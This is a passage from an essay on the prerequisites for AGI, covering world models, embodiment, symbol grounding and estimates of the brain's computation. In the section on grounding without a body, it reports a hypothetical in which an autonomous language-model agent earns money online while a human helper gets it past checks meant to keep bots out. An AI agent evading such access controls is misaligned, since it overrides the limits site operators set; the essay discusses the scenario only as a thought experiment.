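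Researchers trained a network on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal states, although it had never seen a board. Some took this as evidence that a language model can likewise infer the world its text describes. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown, disagrees in his 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient. He points out that the moves of an Othello game determine the whole board, but nobody has shown that descriptions determine the physical world so completely. People can play Othello with pen and paper, but they cannot sweep a floor that way. He also cites evidence that the network relied on rules of thumb that fail in some games, such as treating one square as empty if it had not been played before a neighbouring square.

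The information thesis would be wrong if a model trained on text alone could judge new physical situations as well as people who had handled the objects involved. The situations must be ones nobody has described, because otherwise the model might be repeating a description. A model would support the thesis if it kept making the same errors even with more text and computation, but stopped making them once it trained on video.

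If text leaves out too much about the world, the remedy is to train on recordings, which are abundant. Someone who thinks an AI needs contact with the world can therefore agree that computing power determines when artificial general intelligence arrives, since the main remaining obstacle is the computing power needed to train on video.

### Method

LeCun thinks recordings will not help a system that learns from them the way language models learn from text. He left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs to pursue an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), the company has raised over $1 billion.

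LeCun's argument starts from the difference between a word and a video frame. A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, so if "the cup" could be followed by "broke" or "bounced", it can divide the probability between them. A video frame consists of millions of brightness and colour values, and nobody can list all the possible next frames. Most of the detail is also unpredictable. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), an edited Chinese version of a lecture he gave to computer vision researchers, illustrates this with a camera pointing at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, which the current frame does not show.

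A program that must predict a single value for each pixel minimizes its average error by blending all the possible futures, which produces a blur. Video generators avoid the blur by choosing one plausible future and inventing the details. LeCun doesn't count this as understanding, because a system that has to plan needs to know that a cup will fall, but not the exact pattern of the splash. AMI Labs is instead developing models that ignore unpredictable details and predict an abstract representation of what comes next.

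He also argues that language models cannot plan properly. In the Brown lecture, he described a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model can compare several actions before choosing one. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. Language models write out intermediate steps before answering, but in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he called this a very inefficient way of getting a token predictor to approach reasoning. He accepts that language models are becoming really good at writing code, but he told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", a remark repeated in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

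His best evidence is about driving. He told the vision researchers that developers have billions of hours of recordings from cars, together with what expert drivers did, yet no car can drive itself everywhere without human help. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. If that is right, a shortage of recorded information cannot explain the gap, and this separates his thesis about method from the thesis about information.

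The comparison is hard to interpret because the 17-year-old has also spent 17 years watching things move. LeCun would reply that those years gave her a world model, which is what he wants machines to learn. But a driving system without those years may lack experience and computation as well as the right method, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

LeCun's examples also mix two definitions of AGI. In *World Models*, the slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear the dinner table. Clearing the table does not count under a purely cognitive definition, so his argument also requires that office work depend on the same ability to predict consequences. That is plausible, but language models already complete software tasks that take an expert hours, and it is hard to see how they could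 do so without some ability to predict what a command will do.

Researchers who agree with LeCun about the problem disagree about the solution. Vincent Sitzmann, interviewed in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, agrees that the physical world differs from language because video and actions are continuous. But he thinks models that generate video, the approach LeCun rejects, are an exciting way to train robots. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, also doubts that language models are enough, but he thinks a world model must contain explicit knowledge of time, space and causes that a program can look up and reason with. He expects LeCun's version to be another opaque neural network.

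LeCun's thesis would fail if a model that generates tokens or pixels learned an unfamiliar physical task about as quickly as a person does. Clearing the table and loading the dishwasher would be a suitable test, since LeCun notes that a ten-year-old can do it when first asked, almost without instruction. His own method could fail separately, by doing no better than generative models with the same data and computation. In that case, the problem would lie elsewhere.

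### The body

A stronger claim is that intelligence has to develop through acting in the world, not just watching it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued this in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation". Robots of the time built an internal map from their sensors, planned a route on it and then moved, which was slow and often failed when something changed. Brooks built robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. None of the layers kept a central model of the world. Brooks concluded that the world itself served better than a stored model, because the robot could look again whenever it needed to know something.

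Brooks and LeCun both start from the physical world, but LeCun wants a machine to have a rich internal model that predicts the world, while Brooks thought such models were a mistake. Brooks expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple to add once a machine could move about and react. His approach produced capable small robots, but nobody has yet built one up, layer by layer, to the point of holding a conversation. Language models, meanwhile, became fluent without moving. A defender of Brooks can answer that these models learned from text written by people with bodies.

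The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued from human skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An expert changes gear by the sound of the engine, without consulting a rule, and often cannot state one. Dreyfus concluded that expertise is not a store of facts and rules, and that it depends on having a body and caring how a situation turns out. The first conclusion was a serious objection to hand-written programs, but neural networks learn from examples and do not need stated rules. The second still applies to them. Even if Dreyfus was right about people, machines may reach the same skill another way. Chess masters often see a good move at once, but Deep Blue beat the best of them by searching through vast numbers of positions.

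In "Experience Grounds Language" (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues divided experience into five levels, from lowest to highest: small collections of text, the text of the whole internet, perception, action in an environment, and life among other people. They argued that a system restricted to one level cannot learn everything language conveys at higher levels. A multimodal model that trains on recordings reaches the third level, perception.

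Studies of children give some support to the upper levels. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. The television supplied pictures as well as words, so perception alone was not enough for them to learn the language. But these findings may not apply to language models, which have learned German from recorded text without anyone to talk to.

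Spiegel applies the argument about the body to current AI. In his view AGI must be able to repair a car and untie a knot, and adding image input to a language model will not achieve this, at least in the near term. One reason is that language and image models could grow because the internet already held text and pictures, whereas nobody has a comparable store of physical actions. Another is that developers often train separate components for text, images and actions and then map them all into one shared set of numerical codes. But one picture can have many correct captions, and a robot can carry out one instruction with many different movements, so the shared code loses detail. Each component then fills in the missing detail for itself, and the system has no single concept of an apple, for example. He also argues that these models go against Sutton's Bitter Lesson, because their developers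 decide in advance how to divide experience into text, images and actions. He would prefer one perception system for everything the machine reads or sees, and one action system for everything it writes or does.

Much of this is an objection to how developers build multimodal models, and they could answer it without giving the machine a body. Models that process words and image patches in the same network already partly answer it. The shortage of recorded actions is a stronger reason to think that a machine must practise for itself.

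The evidence that would refute the body thesis depends on how much the thesis requires. If it requires a physical body, a program that matched professionals in every non-physical occupation would refute it for cognitive AGI. Refuting it for AGI that includes physical work would take a system that learned only from recordings and then used a robot's hands competently without practice. If the thesis requires only a loop of acting and sensing, desk jobs and software are not counterexamples, because both can involve such a loop. That version is easier to defend, but developers can satisfy it without building a robot.

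### Two readings of Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. LeCun cited Moravec's paradox in his 2026 lecture to vision researchers, adding that machines can now win at the Mathematical Olympiad but there is still no general-purpose household robot.

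The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept improving the parts of the brain that do it. Moravec estimated that abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing easy because their brains do it so well that they don't notice the work, and they find arithmetic hard because they do it with a brain that evolved for other things. Brooks used the same history to argue that sensing and moving were the hard part, since they took most of evolutionary time to develop.

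Moravec thought this history helped explain why perception needs so much computing power. If so, the paradox is temporary, and machines should see and move well once they are fast enough.

The same history also supports the opposite conclusion. Evolution gave animals fast brains, but also a great deal of built-in knowledge about how the world behaves. A computer as fast as a brain starts without that knowledge, and programmers can't type it in because people are not conscious of having it, so the machine would have to acquire it through contact with the world. The record since 1998 fits this reading better than Moravec's forecast, because computers have passed his estimate of the whole brain's computing power and still cannot clear a table. Those who emphasise computing power can reply that he estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, and that evolution amounts to a very long training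 run, which more computation could replace.

An experiment could help decide between these readings. Researchers would keep the learning method and the recorded data fixed, increase the computation, and measure how well a robot handles unfamiliar objects. If its skill rose steadily towards a person's, a lack of computing power would have been the obstacle. If its skill levelled off and rose again only after the robot had practised in the world, the robot would have needed experience that computation could not supply.

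## The view that language and recorded data are enough

Those who think recorded data is enough argue that an AI may need no senses of its own, whereas Bostrom thought it would need sensory input. They can defend their view by denying that thought requires senses, or that a word must be linked to a thing to mean something. They can also accept that the link is necessary and argue that text already supplies it.

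### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers reduces the case against language models to the argument that they do not think because thinking requires senses and they have none. He disputes the premise that thinking requires senses, which is false if even one being could think without ever having been able to sense anything.

Chalmers calls such a being a pure thinker. It has no awareness of a body and cannot even form mental images. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so they did not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. The floating man has senses he is not using, so Chalmers removes them. To keep the case simple, he starts with an AI system that thinks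 only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless someone finds a reason it is not.

Chalmers looks for such a reason in several theories of the mind. Some psychologists hold that people build all their concepts out of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Other theories tie thought to the body or to the thinker's surroundings. In each case, he finds good support for the claim that some thoughts depend on the senses, the body or the surroundings, but the argument against language models works only if all thoughts do.

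A language model is more like a pure thinker that can also read and write. Chalmers thinks language would greatly extend what such a thinker could think about.

| Concept | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| Two, and, cause, truth, I | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama, water | Only by description, such as "whoever fits these facts" | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
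| Red, loud, painful | Incompletely | Incompletely, though it could use the words well |
| Walking, dancing | In theory only | In theory only |

After reading that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, the being could think about him much as most people do, since they too know him only from the news. The name in the text is connected to Obama through the people who wrote it. With the word "red", the being would be like Mary, a character in a well-known thought experiment who learns all the physical facts about colour inside a black-and-white room.

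Chalmers concludes only that language models' lack of senses is no reason to deny that they think. This leaves open whether perception is a bottleneck, because a thinker without senses could be possible in principle and still be impossible to produce by training. Chalmers assumes that his pure thinker already has concepts and does not explain how it would learn them. He also thinks that a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think.

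Chalmers also makes a more practical argument. Suppose that software wrote out all of a multimodal model's image data as text and gave it to a text-only model of similar design and size. He expects that, if both models were powerful enough, they would answer written questions about equally well, since they would have the same information. This is plausible, but image data written out as text is still a recording. The argument supports the claim that recordings are enough, but does little to show whether the things people choose to write down are enough.

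### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Bender and Koller's octopus fails because it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument assumes a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. They think meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts in the same mind. For example, nobody has seen a prime number, but people understand the term because they know how it relates to whole numbers and division. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, adds "justice" and "quark" as concepts that people do not ground directly in perception. Text is full of relations between concepts, so a model could learn them there.

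If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the fact that a model trained only on text or only predicts tokens does not prove that its words are meaningless. Conceptual role depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another, so researchers have to examine those states. Ellie Pavlick, a computational linguist, likewise argued in 2023 that the question should be settled by studying a model's representations, rather than by thought experiments alone.

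But the same set of roles can fit different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain another substance, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. Chalmers imagines two physically identical systems, one on each planet. The word "water" has the same role in both systems, but it refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet.

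Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they offer conceptual role as an alternative to reference. But their theory then leaves out reference, which matters for a useful AI. A good fantasy novel contains a dense and consistent web of relations among people and places that don't exist. For a statement to be true or false of the world, its words must refer to something outside such a web.

However, people may not need personal contact with something to refer to it. They can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or the long-dead mathematician Peano, because they belong to a community that has long used these names. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's argument that a model trained on a community's writing may inherit that community's references in much the same way.

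### Text as an indirect link to the world

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give the most detailed account of how text could supply the link. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they separate five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to stored sights, sounds and movements.
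- Relational grounding connects a word to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects a system's statements to a store of facts, such as a database.

They argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem. Harnad proposed connecting the word "horse" to stored sensory features of horses, but this connects one representation to another inside the same system. It does not explain why the stored features are about horses. If they are about horses because they resemble them, then the resemblance provides the grounding, and that resemblance needs its own theory.

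*The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in its final form in February 2026, sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must have a history of selection that gave the state the function of carrying that information. Suppose a pattern of activity in a language model responds to text about poisonous mushrooms. The pattern carries information about real mushrooms because the writers of the text, or others they learned from, saw what happened to people who ate the mushrooms. If developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and raters reward correct answers about which mushrooms are safe, training preserves the pattern because it helps the model give those answers. On this account, the pattern now has the function of tracking mushrooms, much as a state in a frog's brain has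 the function of tracking flies because it helped the frog's ancestors eat.

A camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things in the world. A model that receives images may learn only patterns among pixels. In a summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* for a philosophy blog, Mollo and Millière add that attaching a language model to a robot gives its words no new reference if a separate program controls the movement. They consider recent vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, to be better candidates because training selects some of these models' internal states for helping actions succeed.

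The account depends heavily on the feedback. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so if they share a mistake, training favours states that track the mistake. The account is stronger where the answer is tested directly, as when a computer runs the code a model has written.

Two other objections concern the conditions themselves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that language can only produce concepts about grounding, and that a description of a link to the world is not a link. That is true, but a description can correctly explain a process without carrying it out, as a description of digestion does. Mollo and Millière's argument requires the model to meet the conditions, not their description of it. A reader of the blog raised a harder objection, that the controller of a machine such as a heating system seems to meet the conditions too, because engineers also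 tune it until its internal states guide the machine successfully. Mollo and Millière can reply that they never claimed grounding was enough for understanding. But if a device this simple is grounded in their sense, a lack of such grounding is unlikely to be what holds back AGI.

### The argument from prediction

Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough without any ratings. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised a bolder version of this argument. In this version, the world causes much of what people write, and a model can't memorise every sentence it will have to predict. It therefore has to learn something more general, and the most general thing it could learn is how the situations behind the sentences work.

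In the sentence "She ran upstairs with the full cup, and by the top her sleeve was", the next word is probably "wet". A model might predict it because "sleeve" and "wet" often occur together, or because it internally tracks where the liquid goes. Word associations are enough for this sentence, but they help less if the cup has a lid or if she pours out half the liquid first. The more varied the text, the more it helps a model to represent the cup and its contents.

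The weak point is the assumption that a model predicts best by learning to represent the cause. Tide forecasts show how this can fail. A program can predict the water level in a harbour by adding up regular cycles fitted to past readings, without representing the moon or the seabed. It works well until engineers deepen the harbour and the cycles no longer fit. A language model that relied on such shortcuts could do well on text resembling its training data but go wrong when a situation changed in an unfamiliar way.

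Text also reflects the world only indirectly, through a writer. People write down myths, lies and fiction, and a model that has to continue a popular myth predicts best by repeating it. The model may also represent the truth, but only if that helps it predict other text. If no text mentions a physical detail or depends on it, getting that detail wrong never increases the model's error, so nothing in training pushes the model to learn it.

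Mollo and Millière therefore find their claim most plausible in areas with strict rules, such as board games, where the position determines which moves are legal. Elsewhere, they rely mainly on the argument from feedback.

Ma and Narayanan reject the argument. They hold that accurate prediction needs no grounding, and they cite language models that pass the Turing test as proof that the statistics of language are enough. But this assumes that those models have no grounding, which is the point in dispute. Good predictions alone can't settle it, since both a shortcut and a representation of the world can produce them. Mollo and Millière suggest altering an internal state and observing the effect. If the state represents the cup, changing it from full to empty should change the model's predictions about the sleeve.

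### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan take a middle position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They agree with Harnad that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves, but they think a digital environment can provide it. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols. They define intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience, which they draw from five existing definitions.

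They think that, of prediction, motivation, understanding causes and learning from experience, a system can have only prediction without grounding. A system that only predicts has no reason to prefer one outcome to another, so motivation requires something external, such as human ratings, to make some outcomes better. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad and a way to get more of the good ones. None of this requires a physical body. For example, programs have learned chess and Go by playing against themselves.

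Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, stores its memories in files and writes its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell data processing or small programs, compare the returns and expand whatever paid best. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past checks designed to keep bots out, but contributes no ideas.

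The human helper acts as the agent's body, but only for tasks that are poor tests of intelligence. A greater weakness is that the conclusion depends on a list of abilities that leaves out skill with physical objects. The definition of grounding is also so broad that the error messages a program returns could count as grounding. Agents that write and test code would then already have at least some grounding, and whatever they still lack would need another name.

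Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that a digital environment contains too little information to stand in for reality. Samples taken at more than twice a signal's highest frequency are enough to rebuild the signal exactly, and people cannot see or hear improvements beyond a certain level of detail. Recordings could therefore in principle hold everything a person sees and hears, but it does not follow that anyone has recorded what an AI needs, least of all for touch.

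Their concessions matter more for timing. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a sufficiently rich and consistent digital environment is so hard to build. They also accept that learning physical intuition from recordings alone would be extremely inefficient, and that having a body may be the only practical way to learn it. So even if intelligence does not strictly require a body, doing without one could take far more data and computation, which could delay AGI that includes physical work.

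### Harnad's reply to language models

Harnad and his colleagues have estimated how many words a learner must first ground in the senses. They treat a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. Following the arrows often leads back to the starting point, the circularity Harnad complained of in 1990. They look for the smallest set of words whose removal from the network would break every circle. Someone who already knew those words could learn all the others from definitions. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) puts the number at about 1,000, and many different sets of that size would work.

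A child who has learned a thousand words by handling and recognising things can learn the rest from books or a chatbot. But the chatbot has learned no words that way. Harnad compares it to a dictionary, which can teach a reader without understanding anything. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he considers the suggestion that a model is grounded through the people who wrote its text, just as blind people learn about colour from those who can see. He answers that blind people connect what they hear to experience from their other senses, while a text-only model has no experience to connect its text to.

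Much of Harnad's disagreement with Mollo and Millière is about what "grounding" means. Harnad, who says he only skimmed their paper, concluded that they were discussing something other than what he meant. For him, a word is grounded if the system can recognise and handle the thing it names. A text-only model cannot do this, and Mollo and Millière do not say that it can. For them, grounding requires the right causes and the right history of selection, which a text-only model may have. *Understanding AI* (2024) instead treats grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal dimensions, and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. Harnad thinks they do not understand it at all. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand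 language in a non-trivial sense.

Whichever definition they choose, researchers still disagree about whether words mean anything to the model itself. Harnad thinks they do not. Chalmers leaves the question open, as do Mollo and Millière. As with Searle's Chinese room, the answer would not change what a model can do.

Harnad concedes that language models can do a great deal. He distinguishes Turing's test of conversation from a harder test in which a robot must also deal with the physical world as a person does. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) says that language models pass the first test by cheating, because they draw on more human writing than any person could read. If models can do nearly all cognitive tasks this way, their lack of grounding in Harnad's sense will not delay AGI defined by cognitive tasks. Whether they can depends on how well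 they handle situations that nobody has written about, which only experiments can show. A lack of grounding would delay AGI defined to include physical work, although Harnad thinks a robot that learned to recognise and handle things could in principle succeed.

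## How much computation a human brain performs

Anyone who predicts AGI from the growth of hardware needs an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The classic estimates range from Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second to Bostrom's 10¹⁷. Joseph Carlsmith looked for a better-supported estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review he wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for it.

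He wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to be sure of having enough speed for any cognitive task a brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. If a task also needs a body, he counted only the brain's share of the work. He compared himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only one bridge to learn from. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer. Studying the brain can likewise show that a certain speed is enough, but not that a computer needs to be that fast.

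### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Whatever happens inside a cell affects the rest of the brain only if it changes the signals the cell sends out, so a model can leave out everything else. The main signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels from one neuron to thousands of synapses. His estimate multiplies three quantities:

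10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Neurons fire much less often on average than older estimates assumed. Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to do so. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Replacing Bostrom's 100 signals per second with 1 lowers his unrounded result from 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

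The low figure of one FLOP per spike is based on the assumption that a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes a single addition. In a real synapse, the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith raised the upper figure to 100 to leave room for other complications.

A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may recalculate the state of every neuron a thousand or more times a second, whereas this estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, requires 120 FLOP per neuron for each tenth of a millisecond simulated, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich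 requires about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the same number of neurons. Both results fall within the range Carlsmith found for synapses.

Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, though he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He also assumes that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, add little because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. The estimate could be too high, partly because of the duplication among neurons that Bostrom noted and partly because evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one.

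### Scaling up from vision

Moravec started with the retina, a part of the brain whose job a program could already do, and scaled up. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. In a summary of his review, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he objects that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it also anticipates movement and responds when something expected fails to appear.

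Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells. Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by those factors gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain from the network estimate, and 10¹² to 10¹⁵ from Moravec's. The networks may use far more computation than the task requires, but nobody has shown how much less would be enough.

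Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that a network would need 100 times more computation to do it fully as well as a person:

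10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith admits that the 1% and the factor of 100 are "very made-up", and other plausible guesses give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. The estimate's agreement with the mechanistic range therefore only weakly supports that range. Sandberg objects to estimates based on the retina because it is unlike the rest of the brain, and Carlsmith adds that it changes less with experience.

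### Energy and communication

Physics suggests an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so the most it could erase is

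20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Converting bits into FLOP requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. Ordinary addition loses information because the two original numbers can't be recovered from their sum alone. If each operation erased a single bit, a perfectly efficient 20-watt computer could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, an operation erases about eight bits, which lowers the limit to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The multiplication circuits in today's chips discard information at each of many small steps, which lowers their limit to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

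These limits apply to ordinary digital computers. In theory, a machine can do any amount of computation while erasing very few bits, so the brain could take even more FLOP to reproduce. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, and several experts he consulted were confident that the brain operates far below the physical limit. He cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy. If that holds for the whole brain, its 20 watts could process between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, which is close to the mechanistic range.

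The last of Carlsmith's four methods estimates the brain's computation from the amount of communication within it, since extra processors are of little use if data cannot reach them in time. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* counts each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, the same measure of communication that one supercomputer test uses. It then applies the ratio of computation to communication in a few supercomputers and gets 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of one Nvidia V100 chip and judged the brain's to be no better, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either calculation, and the results differ by a factor of about a hundred or more.

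Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both judgements assume that someone has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He also leaves a substantial chance that the requirement lies between the two figures, which are six orders of magnitude apart. He warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

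### The case for a higher figure

Most arguments for a higher figure are about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. Simple models treat them as wires that carry every signal to the cell body. Real dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, these spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body.

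David Beniaguev and colleagues tested in 2020 how large a neural network must be to imitate one neuron from the cortex. They sent random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of the neuron and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Accurate prediction required a seven-layer network, but a network with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the currents through NMDA receptors. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, per millisecond predicted. That is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.

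The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar figure in 2015, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, by including computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. By his numbers, this was nearly two million times the practical speed of the fastest computer of 2013.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now heads Anthropic, argued that dendrites should add little computation because they branch like a tree. Suppose a simple model of a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each, then uses 10 FLOP on a function that determines its response, for a total of 1,010. Now give the neuron ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function before the cell body combines the results. The neuron can do more, but the total rises only to 1,120. This argument holds if the model updates every input at every step. Carlsmith's low estimate, however,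 depends on computing a synapse's effect only when a spike arrives, and recalculating a hundred branches every millisecond could then raise the estimate a hundredfold.

The highest figures come from plans to copy a brain in software. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation that estimated the computation needed at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports that these estimates run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model that treats neurons as populations to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. A network of individual spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸, and a model that includes the chemistry inside cells would need 10²⁵. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants expected the necessary detail to lie between those last two. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) instead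 gives the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. Even that narrower range is wide enough to support almost any view of whether computers are fast enough.

### Copying a mechanism and matching its function

Most of the high figures are estimates of the computation needed to imitate the brain's physical components, and a machine might achieve the same results with much less. A neuron does not necessarily do as much useful computation as the large network used to predict it, just as a hurricane cannot do the work of the supercomputer used to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller network might make the same predictions.

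Carlsmith gives the example of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which produce a rhythm that drives the stomach muscles. Simulating these neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take about 36 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that a program could produce the rhythm without modelling any neurons, using a tiny fraction of that computation. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told him that its biological details also help it move smoothly between different rhythms. Most models fail to reproduce these transitions, and a simpler program could also miss them.

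The brain's energy supply is also evidence against reading 2 × 10²¹ as the number of operations it performs. Even a perfectly efficient 20-watt computer could do only about half that many 8-bit operations. Neurons may still do something that takes a lot of ordinary arithmetic to imitate, but they cannot be doing that arithmetic themselves.

It is hard to say how much could be left out, because neuroscientists do not know what most circuits in the brain are for. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the usual methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in the chip, the methods did not reveal how it processed information.

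AI developers can avoid this problem by training a network on a task without knowing how the brain does it, but training may not find a solution as efficient as the brain's. Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, but the software that developers can find may need more. This gap between what would be enough and what developers may need matters more to the hardware view than the exact number of synapses, and brain research alone cannot close it.

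Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single biological neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network like theirs can. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more than simple models allow, and could strengthen the case for a high estimate of the brain's computation. Christiano is very sceptical that the experiment would work.

### Running a whole brain

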